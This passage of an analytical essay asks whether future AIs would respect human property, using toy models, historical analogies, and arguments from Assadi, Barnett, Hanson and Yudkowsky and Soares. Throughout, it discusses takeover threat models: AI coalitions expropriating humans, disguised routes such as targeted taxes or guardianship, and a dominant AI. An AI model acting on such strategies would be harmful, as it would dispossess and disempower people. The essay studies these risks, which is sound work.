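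Humans could also refuse to build AIs that might replace them. In September 2026 OpenAI said it didn't believe the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). But AI companies plan to hand over more of their research to AIs, and Manheim warns that humans will then be less and less able to make the key decisions. AIs that build their own successors could still align them or refuse to build them, but humans might by then be unable to do either.

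Humans probably couldn't take part in designing a joint successor, even from the start. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that they could neither propose a trustworthy design nor tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them. They could ask another AI to check the design, but then they would have to trust that AI. Humans may be able to upgrade themselves, but they would still be vulnerable to the AIs if the AIs' upgrades were better.

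Humans are therefore likely to lose most of these protections as AIs gain them. The best candidates for obsolescence insurance are AIs that are strong enough to rob humans but not yet able to keep up with their successors, align them or prevent their creation.

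## Would successors honour a norm they did not agree to?

An AI that takes out obsolescence insurance treats humans with restraint in the hope that its successors will treat it the same way, but those successors may not exist yet and have promised it nothing. If they would rob it whatever it did, p1 and p0 are both 0, and its restraint gains it nothing.

Successors could honour a norm without having agreed to it. The young in Samuelson's model never agreed to anything, and people who start work today pay for pensions that politicians designed before they were born. But successors do need a reason to keep the norm once they are strong. They might fear their own successors, as the overlapping-generations game assumes, or other AIs of their time might be able to make them keep it.

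### One AI among many

On 11 March 2024, within a day of Barnett's post, a commenter called Marcel D objected that Barnett had ignored the literature on collective action, which studies why groups fail to do what would benefit all their members. He supposed that a single AI could get away with robbing older ones, and that the norm would break only after many such robberies. A rational AI, he argued, would then see that its own robbery made almost no difference to the norm, and might as well rob before the others did.

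Barnett replied that he had meant expropriation decided on collectively from the start, because a single AI could hardly get away with it on a mass scale. He wrote that if you learned everyone over 90 was about to lose all their wealth, you would infer that society had decided on it together. He said the law would deal with ordinary theft, and that other agents would have selfish reasons to support the law. Marcel D thought the original passage still treated norms as a serious reason not to steal, which he found quite unlikely for a moderately rational agent. The wording may have caused some of the disagreement. The post now contains the word "collectively", but Marcel D's quotation of it does not, so Barnett seems to have added the word afterwards.

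Barnett's distinction answers the objection as Marcel D first put it. Suppose a thousand AIs vote on whether to expropriate humans. One vote is very unlikely to decide the outcome, but if it does, it brings about both the gain and the damage to the norm. The small chance of casting the deciding vote reduces the expected gain and the expected damage by the same factor, so each AI should vote as if its vote alone decided the outcome. A thief differs because it keeps everything it steals, while the damage to the norm falls on everyone.

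But a collective decision need not include every AI. Suppose the thousand AIs would gain 1 each by dividing human property equally. If a coalition of a hundred took all of it, each member would gain 10 and suffer the same damage to the norm as before. In the running example, where safety in old age is worth 16.2, the precedent effect needed to deter robbery would rise from about 0.062 to 0.62. Members of a coalition of 61 or fewer would gain more than 16.2 each, so no precedent effect could deter them.

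The AIs outside the coalition would then have to stop it. Barnett argues that planning a takeover is risky because someone may expose the plan too early, and that more allies make this more likely. A coalition therefore has to be small enough to keep its plan secret and hold on to its profits, but strong enough to win. That would be hard if power were spread evenly among the thousand AIs, but easy if sixty of them held most of it.

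The outsiders must also be willing to enforce the law. *Superintelligence and Law*, a paper forthcoming in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, predicts that AI agents will use contracts and courts to cooperate and compete with others. They would then want the courts to work. But each AI could leave the policing to the rest, so Marcel D's objection applies to the AIs that would enforce the law as well as to those that would steal.

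Barnett's answer also covers only the AIs existing at the time. Even if they all agreed to spare humans, they couldn't make that decision for the next generation.

### Could weaker AIs enforce the norm by refusing to work?

In the AXRP interview, Assadi raised the possibility of a strike by weaker AIs, which could deter even AIs that nothing will ever surpass. How well a strike would work depends partly on how much the strongest AIs earn by employing the weaker ones. In Filan's example, the weaker AIs do 40 percent of the work.

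An organised strike would run into the collective-action problem, since each striker gives up its wages but adds little to the strike. But the weaker AIs could make robbery expensive without organising. If somebody may confiscate an AI's savings, the wages it saves are worth less to it, so it has its own reason to ask for higher wages.

Filan and Assadi gave no amounts, so these are invented. Total output is 100 a year after running costs. The weaker AIs produce 40 and keep 30 as wages, which leaves 10 for the strongest AIs, which employ them. If robbing humans convinces the weaker AIs that they have a 10 percent chance of losing what they save, they need about 11 percent more pay to be as well off as before. That adds 3.3 a year to the wage bill. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, the strongest AIs would lose about 33 in present value, so they would rob humans only if humans owned more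 than about a third of a year's output.

This could protect humans who owned a small part of a very large economy. It would protect them much less at the start, when humans own nearly everything and their property is worth several years' output. For it to work, the weaker AIs would also have to save and be free to turn down work.

Filan objected that the strongest AIs could instead run copies of themselves on the weaker ones' computers. In the example, the strongest AIs gain 10 a year by employing the weaker ones. If their copies produced as much as the weaker AIs do on the same computers, they would gain 40 a year by seizing the computers. The table shows how many computers the weaker AIs would have to destroy first to make seizure unprofitable, ignoring the cost of fighting.

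| Output of a copy, compared with the weaker AI it replaces | Share of computers the weaker AIs must destroy |
|---|---|
| 25% | None |
| 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 75% |
| 150% | 83% |

A threat to break some of the machines would not be enough if the copies were good workers. Assadi thought computers would stay easy to break, because owners spend less on guarding each one as computers get cheaper. Early computers filled locked rooms, whereas he had often dropped his own. Filan expected owners to protect computers better if the computers became very valuable. He also doubted that Claude could destroy itself. Assadi agreed that today's Claude couldn't, but thought that millions of Claudes with jobs and bank accounts would have a strong motive to gain that ability to use in bargaining.

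The top rows of the table cover the simple jobs that Assadi thinks small models may always do best. The strongest AIs could replace any small models they killed with new ones that owned nothing and did not want to strike. Being good at these jobs would therefore protect the existing small models only if new ones were costly or likely to demand the same terms.

The threat to strike has another problem. If the strongest AIs would profit from seizing the weaker AIs' computers, they would profit whether or not anyone had robbed the humans. AIs whose strike would fail are therefore already in danger themselves, and they can protect humans only if something else keeps them safe, such as skills that the strongest AIs lack.

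Where the threat from weaker AIs works, it protects humans by reducing c, the gain from robbing them, but it does not raise the precedent effect. Successors facing the same threat would spare an outdated AI to keep their own workers calm, regardless of how that AI had behaved while it was strong. A dependable threat would answer the objection about successors, but it would also make obsolescence insurance largely unnecessary.

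### How a convention can bind newcomers

Guive Assadi's essay treats secure property as a focal point, which new AIs would respect because they found everyone else respecting it. Drivers keep to their country's side of the road for much the same reason, though very few of them had any say in choosing it.

The comparison is imperfect, because a driver gains nothing by switching sides of the road, while an AI that robs a helpless owner gains the property. Respect for property becomes self-enforcing only if would-be robbers expect others to punish them or refuse to join in. Suppose an attack on human property succeeds only if most AIs take part. Each participant gains 1 if the attack succeeds and loses 5 if it fails, while an AI that stays out gains and loses nothing. Joining is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above five in six. AIs that expect one another to stay out will therefore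 all stay out, including newcomers that never accepted the rule, but the same AIs would attack if they expected one another to attack.

The danger is an event that changes everyone's expectations at once. Assadi thinks expropriation is more likely if a powerful and sharply separate society of AIs suddenly meets human society than if many kinds of AI gradually join mixed organisations. The arrival of a much stronger generation of AIs could be a similar event, and older AIs would have as much reason as humans to worry about it.

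People honour arrangements that earlier generations made. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, notes that Americans with six-figure incomes pay roughly 20 percent of their income to support the old. Few would give that much to a 70-year-old stranger. These taxpayers comply because becoming an outlaw or leaving the country would be worse, and Patel thinks AIs might support humans for the same reason. He adds that AIs that left the legal system would lose out to AIs that stayed and leased factories from humans.

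One of Patel's readers replied that groups that lost all their economic power have rarely kept their political power, citing European aristocrats. This is a serious problem for the comparison, because American taxpayers face a government that retirees help elect, whereas AIs that did all the work might come to control the government themselves. The leasing Patel describes would give AIs a reason not to abandon human property, but AIs strong enough to seize the factories would not need to lease them.

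Governments have also broken promises they inherited, even when this was expensive. In Assadi's example, the Cherokees took up modern farming under a policy of Thomas Jefferson's and made treaties with the United States, but Andrew Jackson's administration later stripped them of their land and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the wars that followed were costly. He blames racism and the government's failure to keep settlers out. If he is right, the case shows that a bad precedent can do damage and that the prospect of damage may not stop a successor from setting one. The settlers who got the land probably suffered little of it.

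Filan drew a different lesson, that property rights are hard to restore once someone has broken them. He imagined each AI having a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating somebody, with the first case making others more likely. As in Caplan's calculation, small risks add up, so among a thousand AIs acting independently, at least one would almost certainly do it. Assadi found this somewhat concerning. He suggested that AIs might police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers. Filan answered that it would have been hard for the country to police Jackson.

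Property can recover quickly from an attack, which also weakens the insurance argument. According to Assadi's essay, Lenin retreated from abolishing property within a few years. The old landowners did not get their estates back, but other people could trade and own things again. If AIs expected property to become secure again soon after they robbed humans, p0 would be close to p1 and they would lose little by robbing them.

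### Promises that successors cannot make in advance

An old AI has the most leverage over a successor before the successor is strong. It might agree to help build the new system in return for a promise of protection later. This creates a commitment problem that being rational does not solve, because the new system would have good reason to make the promise but much less reason to keep it after overtaking the old one.

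Assadi argues that AIs won't unite against humans because they face commitment problems. He adds a second obstacle, asymmetric information: each AI knows its own capabilities, but revealing them to a rival could give away an advantage, so the two may fail to reach a bargain that would suit both. These obstacles make a conspiracy against humans harder, but they also make it harder for successors to give older AIs a promise they can rely on. Obsolescence insurance therefore requires AIs to be good enough at keeping agreements for a norm to last across generations, but not so good that they can safely agree to rob only humans.

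An older and a younger AI could in principle guarantee the norm by building a treaty bot, a jointly designed enforcer that Assadi discusses, to punish anyone who robbed an outdated agent. The bot would have to be at least as strong as the AIs it policed, and stay so as each new generation arrived. It would therefore have to keep upgrading itself, and might not keep the goals its builders gave it. If AIs did learn to build trustworthy treaty bots, they could just as easily use them to enforce a pact to divide up human property.

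### Paying successors to stay loyal

Hanson has proposed an arrangement that would pay the agents who are supposed to protect weaker ones. The philosopher David Chalmers had written a paper about AIs far more intelligent than any human, arriving perhaps within centuries. Hanson replied that the conflicts Chalmers feared were ordinary conflicts between generations. Newer generations compete with older ones for resources, and older generations want newer ones to keep their customs and loyalties.

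Hanson's remedy was strong legal enforcement of two kinds of contract. Under a retirement contract, an agent saves while it is productive and receives promised resources when it no longer is. Under a bequest contract, it leaves money that younger agents receive only if they preserve a loyalty it cares about, which could include leaving outdated agents alone. Hanson noted that ordinary interest rates would give older generations enormous sums to pay with. At 5 percent a year, a fund grows about 130-fold in a century.

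No schedule of payments can make such a contract safe on its own, because a successor strong enough to seize the fund would get the interest as well as the capital, and so would have no financial reason to wait. Hanson argued that descendants would still be reluctant to break a deeply entrenched practice of contract law, because other contracts that large parts of society depend on might then fail too.

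This is still an argument from precedent, but unlike obsolescence insurance, it does not require a successor to expect to become obsolete. A successor that uses contracts every day would suffer at once if people stopped trusting contracts. The argument could therefore hold even for a final generation, provided that generation still needed to trade.

Hanson's own evidence suggests that the damage might not spread so far. He acknowledged that the law now enforces few conditions of the kind he wanted in bequests, out of a distaste for "dead hands" controlling later generations. So courts already refuse to enforce one class of contract, and other contracts still hold. The generations that such a contract is meant to bind also decide which contracts the courts will enforce.

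Successors could also weaken a promise without openly breaking it. Hanson mentioned that crime, fraud, taxation and hyperinflation sometimes dilute retirement promises. A reader of his blog post *Chalmers Reply #2* suggested that a little hyperinflation could wipe out all of humanity's inherited wealth. The reader also imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal. They would subsidise everyone then alive who needed oxygen, but newcomers would have to buy it at the market price. A contract that protected only property ownership would not prevent this.

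Chalmers replied that AIs would be so much more powerful than humans that humans might have too little to offer them, and the AIs might have little incentive to respect human law. Hanson, in *When Is "Soon"?*, answered that people many generations apart have long differed enormously in power. He thought conflicts between generations were manageable mainly because overlapping generations had roughly comparable power. If the next 300 years brought as much change as the last 100,000, but neighbouring generations were still close in power, he saw no reason why the same methods of managing conflict should fail.

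This is a good answer for an AI that has only just fallen behind, but it is less reassuring for one that lasts through many generations, or for humans. If each generation is 50 percent stronger than the last, an AI has two thirds of its immediate successor's strength but less than 2 percent of the strength of the tenth generation after it. Our ancestors give little guidance, because they did not live on, weak and rich, among descendants a hundred generations later. Hanson imagined something similar, with preserved brains revived over the next thousand generations. He doubted that this would make conflict unmanageable, but he offered no example of such a situation.

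Adjacent generations of similar strength could still protect much older ones indirectly. Suppose the tenth generation wants to rob the first. The ninth is still strong enough to resist, and it has a motive to defend the norm because it will soon be weak itself. It could instead join the robbery for a share of the property. But because its own weak stage is close, it would give more weight to the later harm of a broken norm than an AI at its peak would. Successors that felt no loyalty to the norm might therefore have to keep it because the generation just before them could resist. Today's AI models overtake one another often and by small margins, which is roughly the pattern this requires.

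### AIs that coordinate almost perfectly

Assadi's essay argues that the reasons for respecting property will continue to apply if AIs still predict one another's behaviour from their past behaviour. But AIs might find better evidence. The If Anyone Builds It supplement suggests that they could inspect one another's minds for plans to steal. In the AXRP interview, Assadi said he would like to run a detailed simulation of a prospective business partner through a thousand scenarios to see whether the partner would defraud him. If such tests were reliable, AIs would learn nothing about one another's honesty from how they had treated humans, so robbing humans would not harm the robbers' reputations.

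These methods would work better between contemporaries than between generations, because an old AI can't inspect a successor that nobody has built yet and may be unable to understand it when it arrives. But a group of AIs that coordinated almost perfectly could probably also control whether anyone built successors, or make sure they shared its goals, and then it would have little need for a norm.

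Near-perfect coordination might arrive in stages, in which case AIs could still fear one another. Filan thought it would be a crazy coincidence if humans had already found all the big advances in coordination, or if exactly one remained. AIs that had made one such advance would therefore have reason to expect another, which later AIs might make without them. They would want a norm protecting agents that had been left behind, at least until they believed they had reached the last stage or could upgrade themselves to keep up.

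### One AI with no rivals

As Assadi acknowledges, a single dominant AI would have nobody to fear. Hanson conceded that the familiar ways of managing conflict between generations seem insufficient if one machine with unpredictable values unexpectedly takes over the world. The If Anyone Builds It supplement says it is hard to predict whether one AI will dominate. It counts any number of copies as a single AI if they don't seriously compete, so a world with billions of running copies could still contain no AI that needed a protective norm.

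Assadi estimates a 5 to 10 percent chance of runaway improvement in AI software, based on limited data. He calls the estimates of how much extra research improves AI software extremely noisy. He considers the figures from the chess program Stockfish, which has a continuous record of the work that went into it, the most reliable, and they give the lowest estimate. In other fields, economists usually find returns to research too low to sustain runaway improvement, as with soybean yields, but computer chips are an exception.

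The evidence since he last edited the essay in January 2026 is mixed. Epoch AI's count to the end of June showed the lead still changing hands every few weeks, with no developer pulling away, though the public rankings would miss a developer that had pulled ahead with an unreleased model. OpenAI has since released a model that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, so AIs now give substantial help with the research that could produce an intelligence explosion, but that does not show that each improvement makes the next one easier.

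Runaway improvement need not produce a single winner, since several AIs could improve quickly together. One AI could also end up without rivals after improving slowly. Assadi thought both outcomes would be worse for humans than slow progress by many AIs, but not as bad as one AI improving very fast.

The possibility of a dominant AI would do little to weaken earlier AIs' motive not to rob humans. In the running example, suppose an AI has a precedent effect of 0.10 but sees a 10 percent chance that its successor will be dominant and rob it whatever the precedent. Its precedent effect falls to 0.09, still above the break-even figure of about 0.062. The chance of a dominant successor would have to exceed 38 percent before the AI gained more by robbing humans.

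If a dominant AI did appear, though, the restraint of earlier generations would not protect humans from it. Assadi put the overall risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 percent if AIs receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He said much of the remaining risk came from one AI, or a well-coordinated society of AIs, that very rapidly outgrew the rest of the economy and no longer depended on it. He did not think property rights could solve that problem, and preferred separate measures such as punitive damages for companies that come close to causing an intelligence explosion.

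## Could the norm cover old AIs and leave humans out?

AIs could protect every outdated AI and still take everything humans own. Many human rules already have this kind of limit. Farmers, for example, respect their neighbours' property rights but grant none to their pigs. AIs may not share Barnett's view that humans and outdated AIs belong in the same category.

Each generation of AIs could honour a protective norm towards the one before without protecting humans. Humans benefit only if the norm covers them too, or if AIs believe that robbing humans would weaken the norm even though it leaves them out.

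### How much would robbing humans count?

The original condition for sparing the weak assumed that successors would draw the same conclusion from a robbery of humans as from a robbery of old AIs. They might not. Let s be the weight that successors give to the robbing of humans as a precedent for robbing old AIs. It is 1 if they see no difference between the two and 0 if they see no connection. An AI that robs humans then lowers its own later chance of safety by s times the precedent effect, so sparing humans pays when

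δ · q · s · (p1 − p0) · b ≥ c

In the running example, with a precedent effect of 0.10, sparing the weak was worth 1.62, compared with a gain of 1 from robbing them. The table assumes old AIs own as much as humans do, so robbing either group would gain 1.

| s | Value of sparing humans | Value of sparing old AIs | Whom the AI robs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 | 1.62 | Nobody |
| 0.7 | 1.13 | 1.62 | Nobody |
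| 0.5 | 0.81 | 1.62 | Humans |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 1.62 | Humans |
| 0 | 0 | 1.62 | Humans |

This AI leaves humans alone only if robbing them counts at least 62 percent as much as robbing old AIs (s of at least 0.62). A stricter norm among AIs would help humans, because a smaller s would then be enough to protect them. If AIs that robbed the old were certain to be ruined and those that spared them were certain to be safe, s would need to be only about 0.06. Greater expected wealth also lowers the threshold. With s at 0.3, the AI would spare humans if it expected to own about 41 times what it could take from them, instead of 20 times.

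Nobody can measure s yet, and the people who argue about human property don't use such a term. But much of their disagreement is about what would make s high or low.

### Would AIs see it as theft?

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs would see almost no connection between respecting each other's property and respecting that of humans. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they imagine two AIs agreeing to leave each other's things alone unless they negotiate a trade. The AIs could agree to this without declaring that most of the Earth's resources belong to humans, who couldn't put up much of a fight. One AI also wouldn't consider the other a thief for stealing from humans, just as people don't consider a man a thief for collecting eggs from a hen in his barn. Yudkowsky and Soares add that humans did not respect the property rights of dodos, or even those of people from other cultures until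 fairly recently.

In the egg example, what other AIs can infer about a robber depends on who else would commit the same robbery. Suppose 10 percent of AIs would rob anyone too weak to resist, while the other 90 percent would never rob an AI. If a tenth of these safer AIs would rob humans, an AI that robs humans has about a 53 percent chance of being dangerous to other AIs as well. If half of them would, the chance is about 18 percent. If all of them would, it stays at 10 percent, so other AIs learn nothing from the robbery. AIs would therefore ignore the robbing of humans if they expected most safer AIs to do it and treat it as a warning if they didn't, and either expectation could sustain itself.

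Humans also differ from the hen because they already own property, whereas the hen never owned her eggs. The farmer's neighbours grew up under a law that gives hens no rights, but the first AIs to own property would probably acquire it under a law that already protects humans. Before AIs could regard humans as the farmer regards hens, they would have to strip humans of a legal status that the AIs had seen them hold and also held themselves.

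Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such a status would last. They imagine a new city whose laws give most of the property to mice and let the mice make the big decisions by running over a board marked with options. They predict that humans would end up with almost all the real power, though nobody could say when or how.

However, a baby who inherits a fortune understands ownership no better than a mouse does, and courts usually protect the baby's money. So helpless owners can be safe among much more capable agents. But the likely reasons for that protection don't apply very well to humans among AIs. Every adult was once a baby, and many have children, but no AI was ever a human. Filan made a similar point about Assadi's Alaskan example in the AXRP interview. He sees some symmetry between himself and an Alaskan, which makes it easy to believe that he could be next, but he doesn't see the same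 symmetry between AIs that do all the useful work and humans who do none.

Assadi's main reply to comparisons with animals is that people can't explain an offer to an animal. He borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, that ants could clean the insides of pipes if anyone could describe the job and the pay to them. Humans understand trade, so he argues that AIs could include them in the norm. Filan answered that animals do seem to understand not wanting to die, and people don't respect even that wish. Assadi said animals don't follow the norm themselves, since hogs and cattle sometimes kill people, and chickens would too if they were the size of dinosaurs.

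As Filan pointed out, Assadi's argument didn't originally depend on whether the weak behave well. AIs would fear their successors just as much if humans were violent. But good behaviour could still affect whom the norm covers. AIs might decide to protect whoever respects other agents' property, which would include old AIs and peaceful humans. Assadi accepted that such a rule could leave some humans out, and he was "not at all optimistic" about what would happen to humans who went around killing AIs.

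### Which boundary would suit AIs best?

An AI worried about becoming obsolete should want a boundary that will always include it among the protected agents, and several such boundaries are possible.

| Agents the norm protects | Old AIs | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Those that still do useful work | Left out | Left out |
| Those that can use the newest methods of coordination | Left out after the next advance | Left out |
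| Those whose honesty others can verify | Mostly covered | Probably left out |
| Digital minds | Covered | Left out, apart from uploads |
| Those that respect others' property | Covered | Covered while they comply |
| Everyone who already owns property | Covered | Covered |

Assadi's argument is strongest against a boundary based on usefulness, which would exclude retired AIs as well as humans. He compares such a boundary to the rule "He who does not work, neither shall he eat", which he associates with the Bolsheviks' policies after 1917. A boundary based on the newest methods of coordination could also exclude today's best AIs, because later AIs may invent methods they can't use.

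A norm that protected only agents whose honesty could be verified might cover old AIs and leave humans out. If AIs could inspect one another's minds, a successor could probably verify an old AI's honesty, but it might not be able to verify a human's. Guive Assadi's essay notes that people can scan human brains too, but nobody can yet tell from a scan whether a person will keep a promise. One participant in an online discussion of humans' property has suggested that humans could hire AIs with a legal duty to represent them. Other AIs could then verify the representative even if they couldn't verify the client, though the client would have to hope that the representative was loyal.

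The boundary between digital and biological minds looks like the best one for selfish AIs. It protects every AI, however outdated. It would also stop humans from claiming a share of what AIs took from them. Caselli and Coleman (2012), in *On the Theory of Ethnic Conflict*, argue that a group thinking of fighting for a resource has to predict how many of the losers will later pass as winners and claim a share. Many could do so in a homogeneous society, which makes fighting less attractive. Ethnic markers make passing harder, which helps explain why conflict so often follows ethnic lines. A human would find it even harder to pass as an AI.

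Humans could cross the boundary by uploading themselves, if the technology existed in time. With s at 0.3, sparing humans is worth 0.49 in the example. If humans had transferred half their property to their digital copies, AIs could gain only 0.5 by robbing the rest, so robbing and sparing humans would be worth almost the same. But AIs could respond by moving the boundary to exclude any mind that began as a human, so uploading would help only if AIs found such minds hard to identify or valuable to keep.

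### Would AIs stop at humans?

Assadi thinks AIs would be afraid to draw any such boundary, because nobody could be sure it wouldn't move. He cites Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor known for the poem about staying silent when "they came for" other people. Niemöller at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews, whom he defined by religion. The regime defined them by descent. By Assadi's account, Niemöller turned against it when it began to target Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation.

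The example suggests that those closest to a boundary have the most to fear if it moves. Among AIs, these might be uploads, AIs that manage property for humans, or AIs whose wealth depends on human customers. They would have good reason to object to robbing humans. An AI with no ties to humans would worry less, because the boundary could move some way without reaching it.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin offer a more exact version of the fear that one exclusion leads to another in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, a sufficiently powerful group can push everyone else out, and no institution can hold it to a promise to stop there. Suppose three people have nearly equal power and a majority of power decides. Any two could exclude the third, but the slightly stronger of the two could then exclude the other. The weaker one foresees this and refuses to take part, so all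 three are safe. If there were a fourth person, the other three could exclude him and remain stable. When power is fairly equal, only groups of certain sizes last, such as 1, 3, 7 or 15.

In related work on juntas, Acemoglu and colleagues found that fairly large ruling groups can survive for the same reason. Far-sighted members don't start a purge because they know nobody can guarantee it would be the last.

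This supports Assadi's argument when AIs consider robbing other AIs, but it does little for humans. Suppose seven equally powerful AIs share the world with humans who have no power. The seven can exclude the humans and remain a stable group, so none of them is in more danger than before. An eighth AI wouldn't help the humans, because the other seven could exclude it along with them. In this model, a member is safe only if removing it would upset the balance of power among those who remain, and removing powerless humans wouldn't. The model leaves out norms, so AIs might still worry that robbing humans would change what other AIs consider acceptable, but that worry would be the humans' only protection.

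Exclusions of this kind have lasted a long time. Until 1865, American law protected white owners' property fairly well while allowing slavery. White slaveholders had little reason to fear being enslaved themselves, because ancestry determined who could be enslaved, but they did fear revolt by the people they enslaved. Assadi recalled that Virginia's legislature debated abolition after Nat Turner's rebellion, and that someone compared slavery to farming tigers, which may be profitable but endangers the neighbours. AIs would have a similar fear of humans only while humans could still do serious damage.

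### Does it help if humans and AIs are mixed together?

Assadi doubts that AIs would naturally unite against humans. He argues that most ways of dividing the world in two do not lead to war, and that wars of extermination usually come from irrational ideology or from attempts to keep threats credible. AIs could form coalitions that include humans, or fight among themselves. He also finds most leading models culturally familiar, with values closer to his own than the average person's are.

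He thinks that denying AIs any rights would change this by giving them a shared grievance. In 1804, after the slave revolt in Haiti, its first ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of the French who remained there. Assadi doesn't rule out AI nationalism either. Rights would remove one cause of an alliance against humans, but AIs could still form one to take humans' property. They would only have to agree on how to divide it, and wouldn't need to hate humans or try to exterminate them.

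Existing law isn't built around the boundary between biological and digital minds. Salib and Goldstein point out that corporations are non-human agents that already make contracts, own property and sue for damages. If AIs joined this system, they might co-own companies with humans, lend humans money and use the same courts. Excluding humans would then mean rewriting rules that AIs also used.

Shared ownership protects humans less than it seems to. If humans held 40 percent of a company's shares and AIs held the rest, the AIs could use the share register to identify the human owners and divide the human shares among themselves. The company could carry on as before. Mixing human and AI owners would raise s if AIs could no longer tell which owners were likely to be next, but a register of names would make that fairly clear. Mixing would help more where many AIs relied on humans for something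 hard to replace, though Assadi's argument is meant to work even when humans provide nothing.

He offers a more everyday example of very different agents living under the same law. A man selling ice cream on a beach may never understand Amazon's corporate structure or software, yet Amazon doesn't take his cart. Filan restated the principle as saying that agents receive the property rights they can understand, even if others use more sophisticated arrangements they can't. Assadi agreed, provided both sides started in the same property system.

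The ice cream seller example is a good answer to the claim that humans would lose their property merely because AIs had invented forms of business that humans couldn't follow. It is weaker evidence about agents who control the law. Amazon would have to answer to a government that it doesn't run and that the seller can help elect. If AIs ran the government, humans would depend on those AIs wanting to protect them.

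### Taking property without breaking the law

AIs might avoid setting an alarming precedent by changing laws through the usual procedures instead of breaking them. *The logic of commitment*, a book chapter on the rule of law, argues that citizens can't abandon the legal system whenever it proves inconvenient, because they could then no longer rely on one another to enforce the laws that serve them. This gives AIs a reason to keep obeying property law even where it favours humans, but much less reason to avoid amending it legally.

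Taxes are the most obvious method. In the 2026 online exchange about human property, the sceptic observed that his flat could hold several hundred server racks, and wondered how he would pay a land tax set by AIs. Suppose an old AI needs one rack and a human's flat has room for 300. A uniform tax on floor space would charge the human 300 times as much as the AI. Both would pay the same rate, and the old AI could afford to stay where it was. The sceptic also suggested a tax on atoms, since the carbon in his body would be useless to an economy of AIs.

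The defender of property rights replied that humans needn't produce anything to keep up. They could own shares in the whole economy, or gold, and pay their taxes out of the growth. This would work if tax rates were moderate. But if savings earned 5 percent a year and taxes took 7 percent, the savings would shrink by about 2 percent annually and halve in about 34 years. The sceptic expected high rates, because 8 trillion AIs doing all the work would vote to raise them until the 8 billion idle humans died out.

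The defender argues that others could rob the robbers in the same way. This applies to taxes too, but how much it would deter AIs depends on what they tax. A heavy tax on savings would fall on retired AIs as well as humans, so AIs that expected to live on savings should oppose it. A tax on energy might also worry them, since old AIs may run on inefficient hardware. But AIs could tax farmland or drinking water without fear for their own future. By choosing what to tax, they could exclude humans from the norm without naming them, and s would be close to 0.

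Gradual taxation would also be harder to resist than confiscation. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem. Officials respect limits on their power only when it is in their interest, and citizens in different situations find it hard to agree on when to act against them. Open confiscation would give worried AIs a clear moment to object, but a tax that rose by half a point a year would not.

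Guardianship is another possibility. Courts already appoint people to manage the affairs of adults who can no longer manage them. AIs could decide that all humans are incompetent compared with them, and put AI guardians in charge of human property. Humans would keep the title but lose control, much like the mice in Yudkowsky and Soares's city. However, an old AI might seem just as incompetent to its successors, so AIs would have some reason to be wary of a general rule based on competence. They would have less reason to worry about a rule that applied only to humans.

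### What happened in earlier conquests?

Assadi argues that powerful societies have rarely taken everything from weaker ones. Under British rule in India, some royal houses from before the conquest kept their lands until 1948. He said in the interview that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility because this made Mexico easier to govern. He also told a story about the Mongols, who planned to kill the Chinese and turn their country into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, proposed taxing them instead.

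These conquerors spared people who were useful to them. Local rulers kept order and peasants paid taxes out of what they grew, so killing or ruining them would have been wasteful. The humans in Assadi's scenario would do no work, and the AIs would hardly need a human aristocracy to govern the other humans. His examples are therefore better evidence for gains from trade than for a norm that protects those who aren't useful.

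Assadi mentions that the rulers of Hyderabad lost their lands in 1948, just after British rule ended in India. The British had tolerated the arrangement for generations, but the government that replaced them did not keep it. A new generation of AIs could likewise end an arrangement that earlier AIs had kept with humans.

The removal of the Cherokees is a harder test for him. They had taken up modern farming, made treaties, and adopted a system of government similar to the American one. Although they had gone a long way towards joining the system of the people who could rob them, they still lost their land.

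Other tribes took the Cherokees' treatment as a strong precedent because they could expect the same. White Americans seem not to have concluded that their own farms were at risk. So s in the condition was high for the tribes and close to 0 for the settlers. AIs that robbed humans would be in the settlers' position. The extra cost of later wars, which Assadi blames on the removal, arose only because the United States still had to deal with other tribes that could fight. If AIs took all humans' property at once, they would leave no similar group to learn the lesson and resist.

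Assadi finds the British colonisation of Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything was clearly rational. He describes the Tasmanians as isolated for about 12,000 years, during which they lost much of their technology, possibly even the ability to make fire, though he notes that people dispute this. He says they had no central authority for the Europeans to negotiate with. Europeans killed many of them in scattered fighting in the nineteenth century and moved the survivors to a penal colony, where most died. He says a small mixed population descends from Tasmanian women and seal hunters.

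Assadi sees two differences between Tasmania and the case of humans and AIs. In Tasmania, the gap in ability was enormous from the start, and the two peoples had never shared a property system. Filan remarked that the gap between humans and AIs would presumably become that large eventually. Assadi agreed, but expected humans and AIs to have shared a property system for a very long time by then.

The Tasmanian case doesn't show whether a shared legal system would be enough to protect humans, because the Tasmanians faced an enormous gap in sophistication without one. Assadi observes that conquerors tend to take more when that gap is greater. If that pattern holds, the danger to humans would grow with every generation of AIs, and the shared system would have to become strong enough to offset it. None of his cases involves people who shared a legal system with their rulers for generations while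 the gap between them grew as wide as it was in Tasmania.

### Could humans live with losing part of their property?

AIs might be more tempted to take some human property than all of it. In the running example, suppose other AIs would see taking everything as a serious precedent (s = 0.7) but would largely excuse taking half (s = 0.2). An AI would gain 1 from taking everything but lose 1.13 in future safety, so it would refrain. It would gain 0.5 from taking half and lose only 0.32. Humans who still had something to lose would also be less likely to fight. Assadi notes that insurgents can do a lot of damage to a stronger opponent, and AIs could reduce that risk by leaving humans enough to live on.

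Jefferson's policy towards the Cherokees was a plan of this kind. Assadi explained that modern farming would have let them live on perhaps 10 percent of their land, and that the government would have obtained the rest in a "semi-coerced sale" in exchange for ploughs and training. He called this economically rational but did not claim it was just. He also thought the Cherokees might have ended up better off than before.

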